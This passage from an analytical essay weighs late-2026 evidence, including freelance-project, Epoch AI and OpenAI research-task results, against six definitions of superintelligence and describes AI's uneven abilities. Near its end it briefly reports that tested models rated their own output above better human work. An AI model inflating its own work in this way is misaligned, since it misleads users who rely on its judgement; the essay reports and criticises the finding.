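Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus draw opposite lessons because Marcus is thinking of contracts and tax returns, which the methods may not help with, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where researchers can often measure whether a new model is better.

### Three tests of ordinary work

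Three sets of results from November 2026 show how well AI does at work that people are paid for. In each case, the human standard is well below the level of the world's best expert.

| Test | Human standard | Best AI result | What an equally good human would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | the professional who did the same project | 41.3% of projects | at least 50% |
| Epoch AI's own work | an Epoch employee | no task, for any of six models | nearly all |
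| OpenAI's research tasks | a researcher who would need two to four hours | 46% of tasks, unaided | probably nearly all |

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both the older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index.

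A second professional exactly as good as the first would score 50% or slightly more on this test, because judges would prefer each person's work about half the time and a tie counts as a success. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore fairly close to an ordinary professional on average, though it probably does some projects very well and others badly. A superintelligence should score close to 100%. Even a perfect score would not show that it "greatly exceeds" people, because an agent gets full credit for matching one freelancer.

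The index also covers only work that a client can hand over as a project, so it doesn't test whether a system can lead a company through a bad year or win a negotiation against someone who is lying.

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and its employees graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can have a high average and still fail every task, since a report can be mostly good but miss the most important finding. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

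These results bear on Wang's claim that a lack of intelligence is no longer the obstacle. A model that lacked only know-how should do well once it has the right documents. Epoch found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by humans. Those look like failures of judgement, which is part of what most people mean by intelligence. However, Epoch is a single research group, and its staff set both the tasks and the standard. Their list also consists of work that people already do well, which biases it in the opposite direction from a list of open problems.

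OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The figures cover only tasks that staff chose to give to an agent. If researchers keep back tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, 46% overstates what the agents can do. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise since March understates the progress. The low score for serving code also counts against the view that AI is good at whatever can be tested, because researchers can test whether such code runs and how fast. Testing may be necessary for superhuman results but not sufficient.

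### The models that outsiders cannot test

All of this leaves out models that laboratories have not released. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The best mathematical results and the broadest tests of ordinary work also mostly involve different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the 722 manuscripts, and an internal Claude model worked on 3-SAT, while the Remote Labor Index scores are for models that customers can use.

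An internal model might therefore score much higher than 41.3% on freelance projects, and nobody outside the company would know. Some indirect evidence suggests that no such model is yet a superintelligence. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that already had a machine far better than its best researchers at nearly everything would have no reason to set that goal. But this is an inference from a plan, and a test would be much better evidence.

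### Six definitions applied

The table applies the main definitions to the public evidence. It is generous in one respect, because it treats the separate models as one system with the best result of each.

| Definition | Met | Not met | Untested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998: much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | a very large lead at finding proofs | "practically every field" | general wisdom; social skills against able opponents | no |
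| Bostrom, 2014: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | the margin, in theorem proving | "virtually all" | performance after long study of a new field | no |
| Yudkowsky: strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain | strongly superhuman at finding proofs | "each" domain | most contests of persuasion and strategy | no |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level: better than every human at most cognitive tasks | generality | better than *every* human at *most* tasks | a full list of tasks | no |
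| Genewein and colleagues: beats tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | speed, in some mathematics | "virtually all tasks" | whether such a group would have proved the same theorems | no |
| Musk: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | a correct proof | nothing, if joint work counts | whether Claude could have done it without Alpöge | yes |

The top level of Morris and colleagues' scale is the easiest of the first five to reach, because a system only has to beat the best human by any margin, and on most tasks instead of nearly all. Present systems still fall short of it. They lose to individual freelancers on more than half of the freelancers' projects and to Epoch's staff on all of the staff's tasks, so they are not better than every human at most of what people do. Only an enormous error in these tests would change the result, so it doesn't matter here that "virtually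 all" is vague. The result would be the same whether the threshold were 80% of domains or 99%.

Mathematics is the one domain where AI may meet Genewein and colleagues' very high standard. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, far less than a tenth of the ten years allowed to the experts. But nobody has assembled 20,000 people to work on the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't know whether they would have succeeded. The comparison is also unfair to the experts in one way, because Alpöge had Mathlib and they would not. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as "not yet general enough" for AGI.

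Bostrom's qualified use of "superintelligence" fits the strongest systems better. They can accurately be called theorem-proving superintelligences, because they vastly outperform the best human minds at finding proofs. "Mathematical superintelligence" is defensible too, though it is a broader claim, because mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and explain the answers. People did most of the choosing in 2026. OpenAI's staff supplied the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge decided which two ideas to combine.

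### Broad but uneven

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. He may be right that the proof's methods will help little in medicine or business. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a professional on two in five freelance projects.

The old division into narrow and general systems therefore fits the models of 2026 poorly. They are not narrow, because they do thousands of things at about the level of a competent person, but calling them general without qualification suggests a consistency they lack. The same kind of system can refute a central assumption of computer science and miss the main point of a research report. On the evidence of November 2026, the present is close to the world Williams imagines, in which AI solves the toughest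 problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

A jagged profile is also harder to describe than a chess engine's because it changes quickly. The leading score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by more than 90 percentage points in fourteen months, and the leading score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months. Engineers would have had to build a separate program to give Deep Blue a second skill, whereas developers of general models improve many skills at once, though by very different amounts.

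The unevenness also makes it hard for users to know when to trust a general model. Stockfish's users know that it only plays chess. A general model asked to check a lease will give a fluent answer whether or not it is right, and the model may be no better than the user at telling which. When Epoch's models rated their own output above better human work, they were wrong in the cases where a user would most need a warning.
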